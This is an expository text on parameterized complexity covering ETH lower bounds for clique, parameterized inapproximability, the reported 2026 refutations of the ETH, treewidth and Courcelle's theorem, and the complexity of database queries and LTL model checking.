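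If clique had an algorithm with f(k)·N^√k steps, it would solve 3-colouring in roughly 3^(n/√k) steps, apart from factors that depend only on k. With k = 100 the exponent is n/10, and with k = 10,000 it is n/100. Building the graph takes about N² comparisons, which also becomes a smaller power of 3^n as k rises. A large enough k would therefore push the exponent below any fixed fraction of n, which contradicts the ETH. The same calculation works for every exponent that grows more slowly than k, so under the ETH no algorithm finds cliques in f(k)·N^o(k) steps. *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses* (2026) uses this bound to prove hardness for small neural networks and credits it to Chen and colleagues (2006).

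W[1]-hardness is evidence that the exponent must grow with k, and under this bound it must grow in proportion to k. Faster algorithms can still lower the constant of proportionality. A method based on fast matrix multiplication finds cliques in about n^(ωk/3) steps, where ω is between 2 and 2.38. Some researchers had conjectured that this was optimal, but Vassilevska Williams and Zamir refuted the conjecture in 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent is a slightly smaller multiple of k.

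### Does an approximate answer help?

Accepting a clique of 50 vertices when looking for one of 100 does not seem to make the problem tractable. If FPT ≠ W[1], no FPT algorithm can always either find a clique of k/2 vertices or correctly report that there is none of size k. According to *Parameterized Approximation of Rectangle Stabbing* (2026), the same holds for cliques of k/log k vertices, and for k divided by any other function that grows more slowly than every fixed power of k.

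The Parameterized Inapproximability Hypothesis (PIH) is a more general statement of this kind. It concerns constraint satisfaction problems with k variables, where each variable takes one of n values and each constraint involves two variables. In the colouring argument, the variables are the groups and the values are their colourings. The hypothesis is that, for some constant ε > 0, no FPT algorithm can distinguish instances where some assignment satisfies every constraint from instances where every assignment violates at least a fraction ε of them. Researchers often start from the PIH to prove that other problems are hard to approximate.

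*A Survey on Parameterized Inapproximability* (2021) listed deriving the PIH from the ETH as an open problem. This is difficult because the colouring argument produces instances with no such gap. A wrong assignment might violate just one constraint, and a proof of the PIH has to turn that violation into a constant fraction of violations.

Guruswami, Lin and colleagues (2023) achieved this in *Parameterized Inapproximability Hypothesis under ETH* with an error-correcting code, which spreads a single error over many positions. In the codes usually used for such proofs, the number of positions grows with n. Each position becomes a new variable, so the new parameter would grow with n too. Guruswami and colleagues instead wrote each value as a long vector and encoded all its coordinates in parallel, so that the number of positions depends only on k.

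Every constraint is also designed so that a few queries can test it. Some constraints are linear equations between vectors. To test all of these at once, a verifier adds them up with random coefficients. If even one equation is false, the sum is false with at least constant probability. The other constraints apply the same small condition to many coordinates, so the verifier can test those coordinates in parallel.

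The encoding makes k enormously larger, so the resulting lower bound was weak. Under that bound, any such algorithm needs an exponent of at least a constant times √(log log k), and that square root is only 2 at k = 65,536. *Almost Optimal Time Lower Bound for Approximating Parameterized Clique, CSP, and More* (Guruswami, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same team, raised the exponent to k^(1−o(1)), and by 2025 researchers had raised it further to k divided by a power of log k. Under the ETH, finding a clique half as large as the one that exists therefore takes nearly as long as finding the whole clique.

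The main advance of 2026 concerned set cover, the problem of choosing k sets from a collection of n so that together they contain every element. A greedy algorithm, which always picks the set that adds the most new elements, uses at most O(log n) times as many sets as necessary. Guruswami and Ren (2026), in *Almost Optimal FPT Inapproximability for k-SetCover*, showed that it is W[1]-hard to get within a factor of log n/log log n. The best earlier result proved hardness only for the k-th root of that factor. For a million sets and k = 10, ignoring constants, the factor rises from about 1.2 to 4.6. GPT-6 Astra found the proof when prompted by Guruswami and Ren, and the proof of W[1]-hardness uses neither the PIH nor the ETH. *Near-Logarithmic Inapproximability of Parameterized Set Cover* (2026) also proves W[1]-hardness for factors close to log n.

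Approximation helps with some problems. For example, Connected Vertex Cover has a polynomial lossy kernel. But an overseer can't assume that accepting an approximate answer will make a hard problem tractable.

### After the reported refutations of the ETH

In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a refutation of the ETH based on an algorithm found by an AI model. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time as 2^O(n·log log n/√(log n)) for formulas with any fixed maximum clause length. The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n, but that is enough to refute the ETH.

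Brunner and colleagues treat the ETH as false, while Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, makes his conclusions conditional on the reported bounds. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, a computer has checked OpenAI's proof in Lean, a language for formal proofs, though for a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the ETH. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, are organizing an independent review. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien expects the proof to survive, but points out in Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) that people still have to check whether the statement in Lean matches the claim in the paper.

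The new algorithms have no practical use so far. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of this type would beat existing ones on general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

They also don't refute FPT ≠ W[1], because they depend on clauses of bounded length. A clique instance can be translated into a formula with about k·log₂ n variables that encode the chosen vertices in binary. For k = 10 and n = 10,000, this takes 140 variables. But a clause that forbids a particular pair of vertices has to include every bit of both, so the clauses get longer as n grows. Splitting them into clauses of three would add new variables for each one, and the formula would no longer have so few variables.

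Suppose an algorithm could handle these long clauses in subexponential time. For n large enough relative to k, its exponent would be at most 1/k of the number of variables, or log₂ n, so the exponential factor would be at most n. For smaller n, the running time would depend on k alone. Clique would therefore be in FPT. Molter explains that, by this argument, FPT ≠ W[1] alone rules out subexponential algorithms for formulas with clauses of any length, as long as one can compute how large an instance must be before a given saving applies.

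The more precise bound for clique needs a new basis, and Szeider has proposed one. In a graph whose vertices form k rows of k vertices each, the task is to find a clique with one vertex from every row. Trying all choices takes about 2^(k·log k) steps, and Szeider's hypothesis is that no algorithm takes only 2^o(k·log k). This implies the f(k)·n^o(k) bound for clique by the same grouping argument, with rows in place of the vertices of the colouring instance. The reported algorithms are not known to refute the hypothesis, but it is new as a starting assumption, and much of the earlier reason to believe it was that it followed from the ETH.

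The claim that the running time for vertex cover must stay exponential in k depends on a conjecture, the ETH. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that if the ETH is false, vertex cover has an algorithm that is subexponential in the number of vertices. Running that algorithm on the kernel with 2k vertices would take only 2^o(k) steps after the preprocessing.

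Brunner and colleagues propose falling back on the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which is equivalent to assuming that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. This weaker assumption still rules out a running time of 2^(k^0.99) for vertex cover. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) notes that theorists disagree about whether it is reasonable.

The PIH has lost its main support. The theorem that the ETH implies the PIH is still correct, but it gives no reason to believe the PIH if the ETH is false. The approximation results for clique and set cover that assume FPT ≠ W[1] are unaffected.

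Other conjectures about exact exponents have also been refuted. *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refutes one about cliques in structures whose edges join three vertices, using proofs that its authors obtained from an AI model, then checked and rewrote. None of these results removes k from the exponent for clique, so the claim that the exponent grows with k is much better supported than any particular rate of growth.

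## Which properties can be checked in linear time on tree-like structures?

Graph colouring is hard even with three colours, but two colours are always enough for a tree, because an algorithm can colour the root and then give each vertex the colour its parent does not have. Many problems that are hard on general graphs, including 3-colouring, also become easy on graphs with small treewidth, which are close to being trees.

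### Tree decompositions

A tree decomposition covers a graph with overlapping sets of vertices, called bags, and arranges the bags as the nodes of a tree. It has to meet three conditions:

1. Every vertex is in at least one bag.
2. For every edge, some bag contains both of its ends.
3. The bags that contain any given vertex form a connected part of the tree.

If the largest bag in a decomposition has b vertices, the decomposition has width b−1. A graph's treewidth is the lowest width that any of its decompositions achieves. Subtracting one gives trees a treewidth of 1, since a tree needs only one two-vertex bag for each edge.

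A ring of five vertices a, b, c, d, e has treewidth 2. The bags {a, b, c}, {a, c, d} and {a, d, e}, joined in that order, meet all three conditions. Edges ab and bc are in the first bag, cd is in the second, and de and ea are in the third. Vertex a is in every bag, and c and d are each in two neighbouring bags. A clique of k vertices has treewidth k−1 because some bag must contain the whole clique. A square grid of n vertices has treewidth √n.

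The vertices that two neighbouring bags share separate the graph. The first two bags of the ring share a and c, and deleting these vertices cuts b off from d and e. The two sides can affect each other only through the shared vertices.

### Colouring one bag at a time

A colouring algorithm can therefore work through the bags from the leaves of the tree to its root. For each bag, it stores a table of the bag's colourings that extend to all of the graph processed so far.

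With only two colours, the algorithm finds that the ring cannot be coloured. In {a, b, c}, vertex b must differ from both a and c, so a and c have the same colour. No later bag contains b, so the algorithm drops it and keeps the two colourings in which a and c match. In {a, c, d}, vertex d must differ from c and therefore also from a. In {a, d, e}, vertex e must differ from both a and d, but they already use both colours, so the table is empty and no 2-colouring exists. With three colours, the last table has 12 entries.

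If the treewidth is t, a bag has at most t+1 vertices, so its table has at most 3^(t+1) entries. Where two branches meet at a bag, the algorithm keeps only the colourings that appear in both tables. A graph with 10,000 vertices has 3^10,000 colourings, a number with 4,772 digits. If its treewidth is 5, the algorithm needs only about 10,000 tables with at most 729 entries each. If its treewidth is 20, each table may have up to about 10^10 entries, and filling all the tables takes a little over a day at a billion entries a second.

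The base of 3 is probably the best possible. *k-SUM Hardness Implies Treewidth-SETH* (2025) proves that no algorithm can lower it to a smaller constant, assuming a conjecture about how long it takes to find a fixed number of entries in a list that add up to zero. Earlier proofs assumed a stronger version of the ETH, but both it and the ETH would be false if the refutations reported in October 2026 are correct.

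### Finding a decomposition

Computing treewidth is NP-hard, but it is in FPT when the parameter is the treewidth t. Hans Bodlaender's algorithm from the 1990s finds an optimal decomposition in 2^O(t³)·n steps. *An Improved Parameterized Algorithm for Treewidth* (Korhonen and Lokshtanov, 2022) lowered the exponent to O(t²), the first such improvement since 1991, but the running time is no longer linear in n.

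Finding a decomposition is faster if it can be wider than the optimum. The algorithm in Korhonen's *A Single-Exponential Time 2-Approximation Algorithm for Treewidth* (2021) takes only 2^O(t)·n steps to find one whose width is within about a factor of two of the optimum. The constant in the exponent is large, but *Optimized 2-Approximation of Treewidth* (2024), which puts the exponential factor at 1782^t, reduces it to 81^t. At t = 5, this cuts the steps per vertex from 1.8×10^16 to 3.5×10^9, ignoring polynomial factors in t. Doubling the width also enlarges each colouring table from 729 entries to as many as 177,147, but finding the decomposition can still take far longer than using it.

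*Fast and Practical Single-Exponential Algorithms for Branchwidth* (2026) notes that in practice people often prefer exact algorithms with exponential worst-case running times, because the running times of the FPT algorithms depend too heavily on t. One such exact algorithm, published by Hisao Tamaki in 2017, works well on real graphs.

A decomposition is much easier to check than to find, since a program only has to test the three conditions. If an AI system supplies a decomposition along with a large structure, the overseer does not have to search for one.

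### A logic for graph properties

Vertex cover, dominating set and many other problems have similar algorithms, each with its own kind of table. Courcelle's theorem covers all of them at once, because each property can be written as a formula of monadic second-order logic (MSO).

An MSO formula has variables for single vertices and for sets of vertices. It can test whether two vertices are equal or adjacent and whether a vertex belongs to a set. It combines these tests with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "implies" (→), and it can quantify over both kinds of variable with "there exists" (∃) and "for all" (∀). The following formula expresses 3-colourability:

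∃R ∃G ∃B [ ∀x (x∈R ∨ x∈G ∨ x∈B) ∧ ∀x ∀y (adjacent(x, y) → ¬(x∈R ∧ y∈R) ∧ ¬(x∈G ∧ y∈G) ∧ ¬(x∈B ∧ y∈B)) ]

In words, there are red, green and blue sets such that every vertex is in at least one of them and no two adjacent vertices are in the same one. A vertex may be in two of the sets, in which case we can give it either colour.

First-order logic is the part of MSO without set variables. An algorithm can test any fixed first-order formula in polynomial time on all graphs, whereas testing the formula above is NP-complete even though it is also fixed. An extension called MSO₂ adds variables for sets of edges, so it can express that a graph has a cycle through all its vertices. MSO cannot compare the sizes of two sets, so it cannot require that a colouring use all three colours equally often.

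### Courcelle's theorem

Bruno Courcelle proved in 1990 that an algorithm can decide whether a graph with n vertices and treewidth t satisfies an MSO formula φ in f(φ,t)·n steps, for some computable function f. The problem is therefore in FPT with the formula and treewidth together as the parameter. The theorem also holds for MSO₂, and it extends to finding the smallest set that satisfies a formula, such as the smallest vertex cover.

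The proof replaces the colouring table with a more general summary of each piece of the graph, called its type. Two pieces with the same bag have the same type if every formula with the same arrangement of quantifiers as φ has the same truth value on both. Swapping one piece for another of the same type never changes whether the whole graph satisfies φ.

*Fine-Grained Bounds for Courcelle's Theorem* (Lokshtanov, Panolan and colleagues, 2026) describes types as nested sets. For a formula without quantifiers, the type records which of the vertices named so far are equal or adjacent and which sets they belong to. Each block of quantifiers of the same kind adds a layer, so that the type becomes the set of all lower-level types that can result from choosing values for the block's variables. To evaluate a formula that begins with ∃, the algorithm tests whether some member of this set satisfies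 the rest of the formula, and for ∀ it tests whether all members do.

For a given φ and t, there are only finitely many types, however large the graph is. When two pieces are joined at a bag, their types determine the type of the result. The algorithm can therefore compute the type at each bag from the types at the bags below it and read off the answer at the root.

The same argument works with a tree automaton, a machine with finitely many states that processes a tree from the leaves to the root. Its state at each node depends only on the node's label and the states at its children, so the states play the role of types. Kreutzer uses automata to explain the algorithm for trees in *On the Parameterized Intractability of Monadic Second-Order Logic*. The algorithm first converts φ into an automaton, which can take very long, but the time depends only on φ. It then runs the automaton on the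 tree in linear time.

*Courcelle's Theorem in Truly Linear FPT* (Korhonen, Lokshtanov and Saurabh, July 2026) replaces the product of f and n with a sum. Its algorithm takes O(n+m) + f(φ,t) steps on a graph with m edges. The algorithm does not make f smaller, but if f and n + m are both around a billion, it takes a few billion steps instead of 10^18.

### A tower of exponentials

The function f grows extremely fast because the number of types can grow exponentially at each level, with N types on one level forming up to 2^N sets on the next. Automata can grow in the same way. To negate a formula, the standard construction first converts its automaton into one with only one possible move in each situation, which can turn N states into 2^N.

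Starting from 2, repeated exponentiation gives 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits. A function is elementary if it is bounded by a tower of exponentials of fixed height. In Courcelle's theorem, the height of the tower bounding f grows with the formula, so f is not elementary.

Frick and Grohe (2002), in *The complexity of first-order and monadic second-order logic revisited*, proved that unless P = NP, no algorithm tests MSO formulas of length k on words of length n in f(k)·p(n) steps for any elementary function f and polynomial p. A word is a string of letters, so this limit holds even for the simplest kind of tree. They proved the same limit for first-order logic under a stronger assumption.

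Short formulas can compare enormous numbers encoded as trees. In one encoding, a number's node has one child for each binary digit, and each child records the digit and its position. Two numbers are equal if they have the same digit in every position, so a formula comparing them only has to match up positions, which are exponentially smaller than the numbers themselves.

For example, a number below 65,536 has 16 binary digits, so the positions of its digits are numbers below 16. Those numbers have four digits, with positions below 4, and these positions have two digits, with positions below 2. Each round adds only a few quantifiers. Three rounds get from single binary digits to numbers below 65,536, and a fourth gets to numbers below 2^65,536.

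With such comparisons, a very short formula can express an NP-complete problem on an instance of size n encoded in the structure. If f were elementary, its value for that formula would be smaller than n for all large n. Checking the formula would then solve the NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

### What each quantifier costs

The tower must grow, but one kind of formula may need only one exponential while another needs three. In June 2026, Lokshtanov and colleagues presented nearly exact heights at STOC, a leading theory conference. Their bounds apply to formulas that begin with all their quantifiers, in d blocks that each contain only ∃ or only ∀. A more general version covers other formulas. The table counts blocks from the outermost inwards.

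| What grows while the rest stays fixed | Height of the tower |
|---|---|
| Number of vertex variables in block i | i |
| Number of set variables in any block except the last | d |
| Number of set variables in the last block | 1 |
| Treewidth t | d−1 |
| Number of vertices n | 0 (linear) |

The formula for 3-colourability has two blocks, one that chooses the three sets and one that ranges over vertices. The treewidth therefore appears in a single exponential, as it did in the colouring tables. For a fixed formula, the running time is polynomial in t with one block and doubly exponential with three. If we replace the polynomial at the top of the tower with t itself, then at t = 5 the factor is 32 for two blocks, about 4.3 billion for three, and 2 to the power of 4.3 billion for four.

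Sets in the last block add little computation because no quantifier follows them, so the rest of the formula can refer only to vertices already named. With s sets and k named vertices, there are at most 2^(s·k) combinations of memberships to try. These sets also do not increase the number of types, since every combination is available in every graph.

A set from an earlier block adds more to the running time, because a later quantifier can range over every vertex in the graph and the formula can test whether each one is in the set. The set then works like a colouring of the whole graph, which every later layer of the type must account for. The number of such sets therefore appears at the top of the tower.

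Frick and Grohe's encoding uses about two quantifier blocks per level of the tower, so it proves only about half the height. Lokshtanov and colleagues close this gap with an encoding that uses one block per level, and also prove bounds for set variables and treewidth. Their lower bounds assume the ETH, so the bounds would no longer be supported if the reported refutations of the ETH are correct. In that case, f would still not be elementary, because Frick and Grohe's result for MSO assumes only P ≠ NP, but the exact height of the tower would be open again.

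These bounds describe only the worst formula with a given arrangement of quantifiers. Assuming P ≠ NP, no program can decide for every MSO formula whether some polynomial-time algorithm tests it on all graphs. To prove this, Lokshtanov and colleagues take any formula φ and combine it with 3-colourability in two ways. If some connected graph satisfies φ, at least one of the two properties is NP-hard to test. Otherwise no graph has either property, and both are trivial to test. A program that could tell these cases apart would decide whether some connected graph satisfies φ, which is undecidable. An overseer therefore has no general method for telling from a specification alone whether it is easy to check.

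### How far can treewidth grow?

Courcelle's theorem applies to any class of graphs whose treewidth stays below some constant. Kreutzer and Tazari (2010), in *Lower Bounds for the Complexity of Monadic Second-Order Logic*, showed that it can't be extended much further. Suppose a class contains every subgraph of each of its members and its treewidth grows faster than every fixed power of log n. Then testing MSO₂ formulas on that class is not even in XP, with formula length as the parameter, unless every problem in the polynomial hierarchy has a subexponential algorithm. The reported algorithms for 3-SAT don't imply subexponential algorithms for the whole hierarchy, so they don't undermine the result. The result also requires that the treewidths in the class have no large gaps and that examples are not too slow to construct, as Ganian, Hliněný and colleagues explain in *Lower Bounds on the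 Complexity of MSO1 Model-Checking*.

Square grids are on the hard side, since the treewidth of a grid with n vertices is √n, which eventually exceeds every power of log n. The situation is less clear between constant treewidth and this boundary. Kreutzer mentions a class of graphs whose treewidth grows like log n and on which MSO₂ is still tractable. For coloured graphs, *On Brambles, Grid-Like Minors, and Parameterized Intractability of Monadic Second-Order Logic* (2009) places the hard side at treewidth log^c n with c above 24.

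These results describe asymptotic growth and don't give a treewidth threshold for graphs of practical size. A graph with n vertices has treewidth below n, and (log₂ n)^24 is larger than n until n reaches about 10^54. In practice, the treewidth must be small enough for the tables to fit in memory. Treewidth is bounded for some useful classes of graphs, such as the control-flow graphs of C programs without "goto".

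### Stricter parameters, shorter towers

A parameter that restricts the graph more than treewidth does can make f much smaller. Lampis (2009) proved in *Algorithmic Meta-theorems for Graphs of Bounded Vertex Cover* that when the parameter is the size of the smallest vertex cover, f is only doubly exponential for MSO and singly exponential for first-order logic.

Suppose that every edge of a graph touches at least one of five vertices. Each of the other vertices can only be adjacent to those five, so there are at most 2^5 = 32 kinds, according to which of the five they are adjacent to. A first-order formula with three quantifiers can't distinguish three vertices of the same kind from a million, so an algorithm can keep up to three of each kind and delete the rest. This leaves at most 101 vertices. Trying all values of three variables then takes about a million steps, plus the time to read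 the graph. For MSO, the algorithm must keep more vertices of each kind and also try sets of vertices, which adds the second exponential.

Limiting a tree to a single long path helps less than limiting its depth. Lampis (2014), in *Model Checking Lower Bounds for Simple Graphs*, proved that f can't be elementary for MSO even on paths without labels, unless E = NE, the counterpart of P = NP for computations that take 2^O(n) steps. He uses the path as the tape of a Turing machine and constructs a formula that checks the machine's computation. On coloured trees of depth d, d+1 levels of exponentials are enough, and under the ETH they are necessary. The tower of exponentials for MSO is therefore unbounded only when the trees can contain arbitrarily long paths.

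First-order formulas are easier to check on path-like graphs. Lampis (2022) showed in *First Order Logic on Pathwidth Revisited Again* that f is elementary for graphs of bounded pathwidth. Pathwidth is defined like treewidth, except that the bags must form a path. This result is consistent with Frick and Grohe's result for words, because formulas on words can also test which of two letters comes first, however far apart they are.

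### What MSO solvers manage in practice

A general solver takes a graph and a formula as input. Bannach and Berndt (2018), in *Practical Access to Dynamic Programming on Tree Decompositions*, compared two such solvers, D-Flat and Sequoia, with their own, Jatatosk. They also included a program written just for 3-colouring, whose dynamic programming takes about 120 lines of Java.

Jatatosk accepts only a small part of MSO. Each formula starts with existential quantifiers (∃) over sets, followed by a list of simple conditions with at most two vertex variables each. Such formulas can express 3-colouring, vertex cover and dominating set, and built-in quantifiers for connected sets and forests let them express more properties. This restriction lets users calculate a bound on the running time from the formula. If the largest bag has b vertices, the bound is about 3^b for 3-colouring and 8^b for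 dominating set, ignoring polynomial factors. At treewidth 11, where b = 12, these are roughly 530,000 and 69 billion.

The test graphs, which included public transport networks, had 18 to 956 vertices and treewidth 3 to 13. The times for 3-colouring on a four-core computer were:

| Solver | Average time (s) | Median time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Program for 3-colouring only | 37 | 21 |
| Jatatosk | 43 | 24.5 |
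| D-Flat | 478 | 3.5 |
| Sequoia | 715 | 20.5 |

D-Flat had the lowest median time, but its average was more than a hundred times higher because it was very slow on some graphs. Jatatosk was much more consistent and nearly as fast on average as the program written for this one problem. Bannach and Berndt concede that the comparison is not entirely fair, since D-Flat and Sequoia solve a more general problem.

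## Does a short specification make a large object easy to check?

Courcelle's theorem requires an object with small treewidth, which many databases and networks don't have. Whether a short specification still makes them easy to check depends mostly on how many of their elements it compares with one another.

### One query on a growing database

A relational database is a collection of tables. Schmitz, in *Model-Checking Finite Structures*, uses a small one with a table of people and their professions. Aretha, Bob and Freddie each have two or more professions, while Billie is only a singer. The following first-order formula asks for every person x who has two different professions:

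∃p ∃q (Profession(x, p) ∧ Profession(x, q) ∧ p ≠ q)

The simplest program compares every row of the table with every row. That takes 81 comparisons for nine rows and 10^12 for a million rows, or about 17 minutes at a billion steps a second. An index would make this much faster, but even the naive method's running time grows only quadratically, because the query stays the same while the table grows. In general, an algorithm can evaluate a first-order query φ on a database with n elements in about |φ|·n^w steps, where |φ| is the length of the query and w is the largest number of variables it uses at once.

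In 1982 Moshe Vardi proposed separate measures of how hard it is to evaluate a database query. Data complexity treats the query as fixed and counts only the database as input, while combined complexity counts both. For first-order queries, evaluation takes polynomial time when the query is fixed, but the combined problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes, and it contains NP and the whole polynomial hierarchy.

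The combined problem is this hard even if the database has only two elements. The proof uses logical formulas that quantify over truth values, such as "for every value of a there is a value of b such that a and b differ". Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete. To turn the formula into a query, we let one element stand for "true" and the other for "false" and keep the quantifiers as they are. A query with 100 variables then has about 10^30 combinations of values, even though the database still has only two elements.

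Vardi, in *Database Queries*, illustrates the difference with a database of size 10^9 and a query of size 100. He asks whether it is worse to double the database or the query. Suppose a query with five variables takes n^5 steps on a database of size n. Doubling the database multiplies the time by 32, while doubling the number of variables multiplies it by 10^45. Classical complexity theory measures running time only against the total size of the input, which barely changes when the query doubles.

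### What "polynomial for each fixed query" hides

Data complexity has the same weakness that classical complexity theory had for clique, because it treats n^2 and n^40 alike as long as the exponent depends only on the query. In *On the Complexity of Database Queries*, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1997) objected that the query length q matters even though queries are much smaller than databases, since a running time of n^q is impractical for huge n even when q is small. They proposed making q a parameter.

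To see why the exponent is a real problem, take a graph stored as a table E of its edges. This query asks whether the graph has a clique of four vertices:

∃x₁ ∃x₂ ∃x₃ ∃x₄ (E(x₁, x₂) ∧ E(x₁, x₃) ∧ E(x₁, x₄) ∧ E(x₂, x₃) ∧ E(x₂, x₄) ∧ E(x₃, x₄))

A query for a clique of k vertices needs k variables and k(k−1)/2 conditions, so it is still short at k = 10, with 45 conditions. Its length depends only on k, and an FPT algorithm for evaluating queries would therefore put clique in FPT.

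The clique query is a conjunctive query, which uses only "there exists" and "and" and corresponds to the simplest and most common kind of database request. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that evaluating conjunctive queries is W[1]-complete when the parameter is the length of the query, so the problem is as hard as clique but no harder. Allowing "or" does not change this. Allowing negation as well gives all first-order queries, and evaluating those is hard for every level of the W-hierarchy.

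Schmitz gives the exact class for first-order queries, AW[∗]. Its standard problem resembles deciding whether a nondeterministic Turing machine has a short accepting computation, except that an opponent chooses some of the moves. The machine accepts if it can reach an accepting state within k steps no matter what the opponent does. Each switch from ∃ to ∀ in a query gives the opponent the next choice.

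These results assume that the classes differ from FPT, but query languages with recursion require no assumption. Recursive queries can express that two people are connected by a chain of acquaintances of any length, which no first-order query can. Vardi proved that some recursive queries of length polynomial in k can be evaluated in n^k steps but not in n^(k−1).

### Queries with an easy shape

A conjunctive query is acyclic if we can arrange its conditions as the nodes of a tree so that the conditions containing any one variable form a connected part of the tree. Tree decompositions have the same requirement, with each condition here acting as a bag.

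Suppose the database also records where people were born, and the query asks whether any actor was born in the USA. One condition links a person to a city, another links the person to the profession "actor", and a third links the city to the USA. The condition that mentions both person and city goes at the root of the tree, with the other two below it. The program deletes every row of the table of people whose person is not listed as an actor, and then every row whose city is not in the USA. If any row remains, the answer is "yes". Aretha is an actor born in Memphis, so her row remains.

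For larger trees the program works from the leaves to the root in the same way. It only deletes rows, so it never builds a table larger than the ones it started with. Mihalis Yannakakis's method takes about |φ|·n·log n steps, where n is now the total size of the tables. For a query of length 100 and a database of size 10^6, that is about 2×10^9 steps, or two seconds. The query's length is no longer in the exponent, so even the combined problem can be solved in polynomial time.

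A longer query can be easier than a shorter one. A query with three conditions that link x to y, y to z and z to x is cyclic. Adding a condition on all three variables, such as membership in a table of approved triples, makes the query acyclic because the new condition can serve as the root of the join tree. The program then only has to go through the rows of that table.

Most queries with cycles are not as hard to evaluate as clique either. Vardi attributes slow evaluation to large intermediate results. In a query over five tables, combining three of them may produce an enormous table even if combining all five leaves nothing. The number of variables in the query limits how wide these intermediate tables get, and a query can often reuse its variables. For example, the obvious query for a chain of ten links through a network uses eleven variables. But once the query has moved from x to y,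 it no longer needs x and can reuse that name for the next point, so two variables are enough. On a network of 1,000 points, this reduces the bound on evaluation time from about 10^33 steps to about 10^6, apart from a factor for the length of the query.

Phokion Kolaitis and Vardi showed that a query can be written with k variables exactly when its graph has treewidth below k. This graph has one vertex for each variable and an edge between any two variables that appear in the same condition. A chain has treewidth 1, so a chain query needs two variables. The graph of the k-clique query is a clique with treewidth k − 1, so that query needs all k.

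Here t is the treewidth of the specification, and the running time is about |φ|·n^(t+1), which is polynomial for each fixed t but has an exponent that grows with t. Courcelle's theorem instead concerns the treewidth of the object, and keeps it out of the exponent of n. In experiments that Vardi describes, he and a colleague used heuristics to choose an evaluation order with small treewidth, and the improvement for large conjunctive queries was exponential.

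Acyclic queries are easy to evaluate, but small additions to the query language can make them hard. If an acyclic query may also require some of its variables to have different values, it can express the problem of finding a path through k different vertices, so evaluation becomes NP-complete when both the query and the database count as input. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that evaluating such queries is still in FPT with the query length as the parameter, with a running time almost linear in the size of the database and the output. If the query may instead require one value to be smaller than another, the problem is hard even with that parameter.

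The path example shows why requiring the vertices to be different is manageable. The program colours every vertex at random with one of k colours and looks for a path whose vertices all have different colours. While building such a path, it only has to store which colours it has used, not which vertices, and there are only 2^k sets of colours. With k = 10, a particular path of ten vertices gets ten different colours with probability 10!/10^10, or about 0.036%, so the program needs around 2,800 random colourings on average, a number that depends only on k.

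### Properties of a run

Engineers who verify hardware and software often write specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for properties of runs. A run is an infinite sequence of states that a system can pass through. Besides "and", "or" and "not", LTL has operators such as G ("always from now on"), F ("now or at some later time") and U ("until"). For example, this formula has ten symbols if we leave out the brackets:

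G(request → F grant) ∧ G F ¬busy

The task is to decide whether all runs of a system satisfy a formula, given a complete list S of the system's states and the transitions between them. The formula requires that every request is eventually granted and that the system is free again and again.

LTL checking is PSPACE-complete, as is evaluating first-order queries. But Orna Lichtenstein and Amir Pnueli observed in 1985 that it takes O(|S|·2^|φ|) steps, where |S| is the size of the system and |φ| is the length of the formula, so it is in FPT with |φ| as the parameter. The hard instances in the PSPACE-hardness proof need long formulas.

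To find a run that violates the formula, the algorithm builds an automaton that reads runs state by state and accepts those that violate it. Each state of the automaton records which parts of the formula the rest of the run has to satisfy or violate, so the automaton has roughly 2^|φ| states. The algorithm then pairs every state of the system with every state of the automaton and searches the resulting graph for a cycle that corresponds to a violation, which takes time linear in the size of the graph.

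For our formula and a system with a million states and one transition per state, the bound is 2^10·10^6, or about a billion steps, which takes about a second. Doubling the number of states doubles the bound, and so does adding one symbol to the formula. With a 40-symbol formula and the same system, the bound rises to about 35 years.

The automaton for this formula is much smaller than the bound. A run violates the formula if some request is never granted or if the system is busy forever from some point on. The automaton needs only three states: one in which it waits, one for a request that stays ungranted, and one for a system that stays busy. With three states, the graph has three million nodes instead of a billion.

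Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen (2002), in *A Parametric Analysis of the State Explosion Problem in Model Checking*, note that people often call model checking linear because φ is small in practice and S is huge. The bound is linear in the length of a complete list of states, which may be exponentially longer than a description of the system by its components.

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis presented LTL model checking as the kind of result that database theory should aim for. A first-order query with k variables can pick k elements anywhere in the database and compare every pair. An algorithm checking an LTL formula φ moves along a run, and at each point it only has to store which parts of φ remain to be checked. The amount it stores depends on φ and not on n.

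The choice of specification language also affects checking time, even when two languages can express the same properties. Work that began with Hans Kamp in 1968 established that LTL and first-order logic with an order on positions can express exactly the same properties of runs. But a first-order formula can be far shorter than any equivalent LTL formula. This is why the time to check LTL is singly exponential in the length of the formula, while Frick and Grohe could rule out any elementary dependence on formula length for first-order logic on words. The length of a specification alone therefore does not determine how long it takes to check.

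### Databases on which every first-order query is tractable

First-order queries also become easier when the object has the right structure, even if its treewidth is large. On a road map where at most four roads meet at any junction, there are at most 1 + 4 + 12 + 36 = 53 junctions within three steps of a given junction, counting the junction itself, however large the map is.

Haim Gaifman proved that every first-order formula is equivalent to a combination of statements about such local surroundings, each of the form "there are m points, far apart from each other, whose surroundings look like this". The number m and the radius of the surroundings depend only on the formula. A program can therefore examine each junction's surroundings separately and then look for enough matching junctions that are far apart. For a fixed formula and a fixed limit on the number of roads at each junction, the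 time this takes grows linearly with the size of the map.

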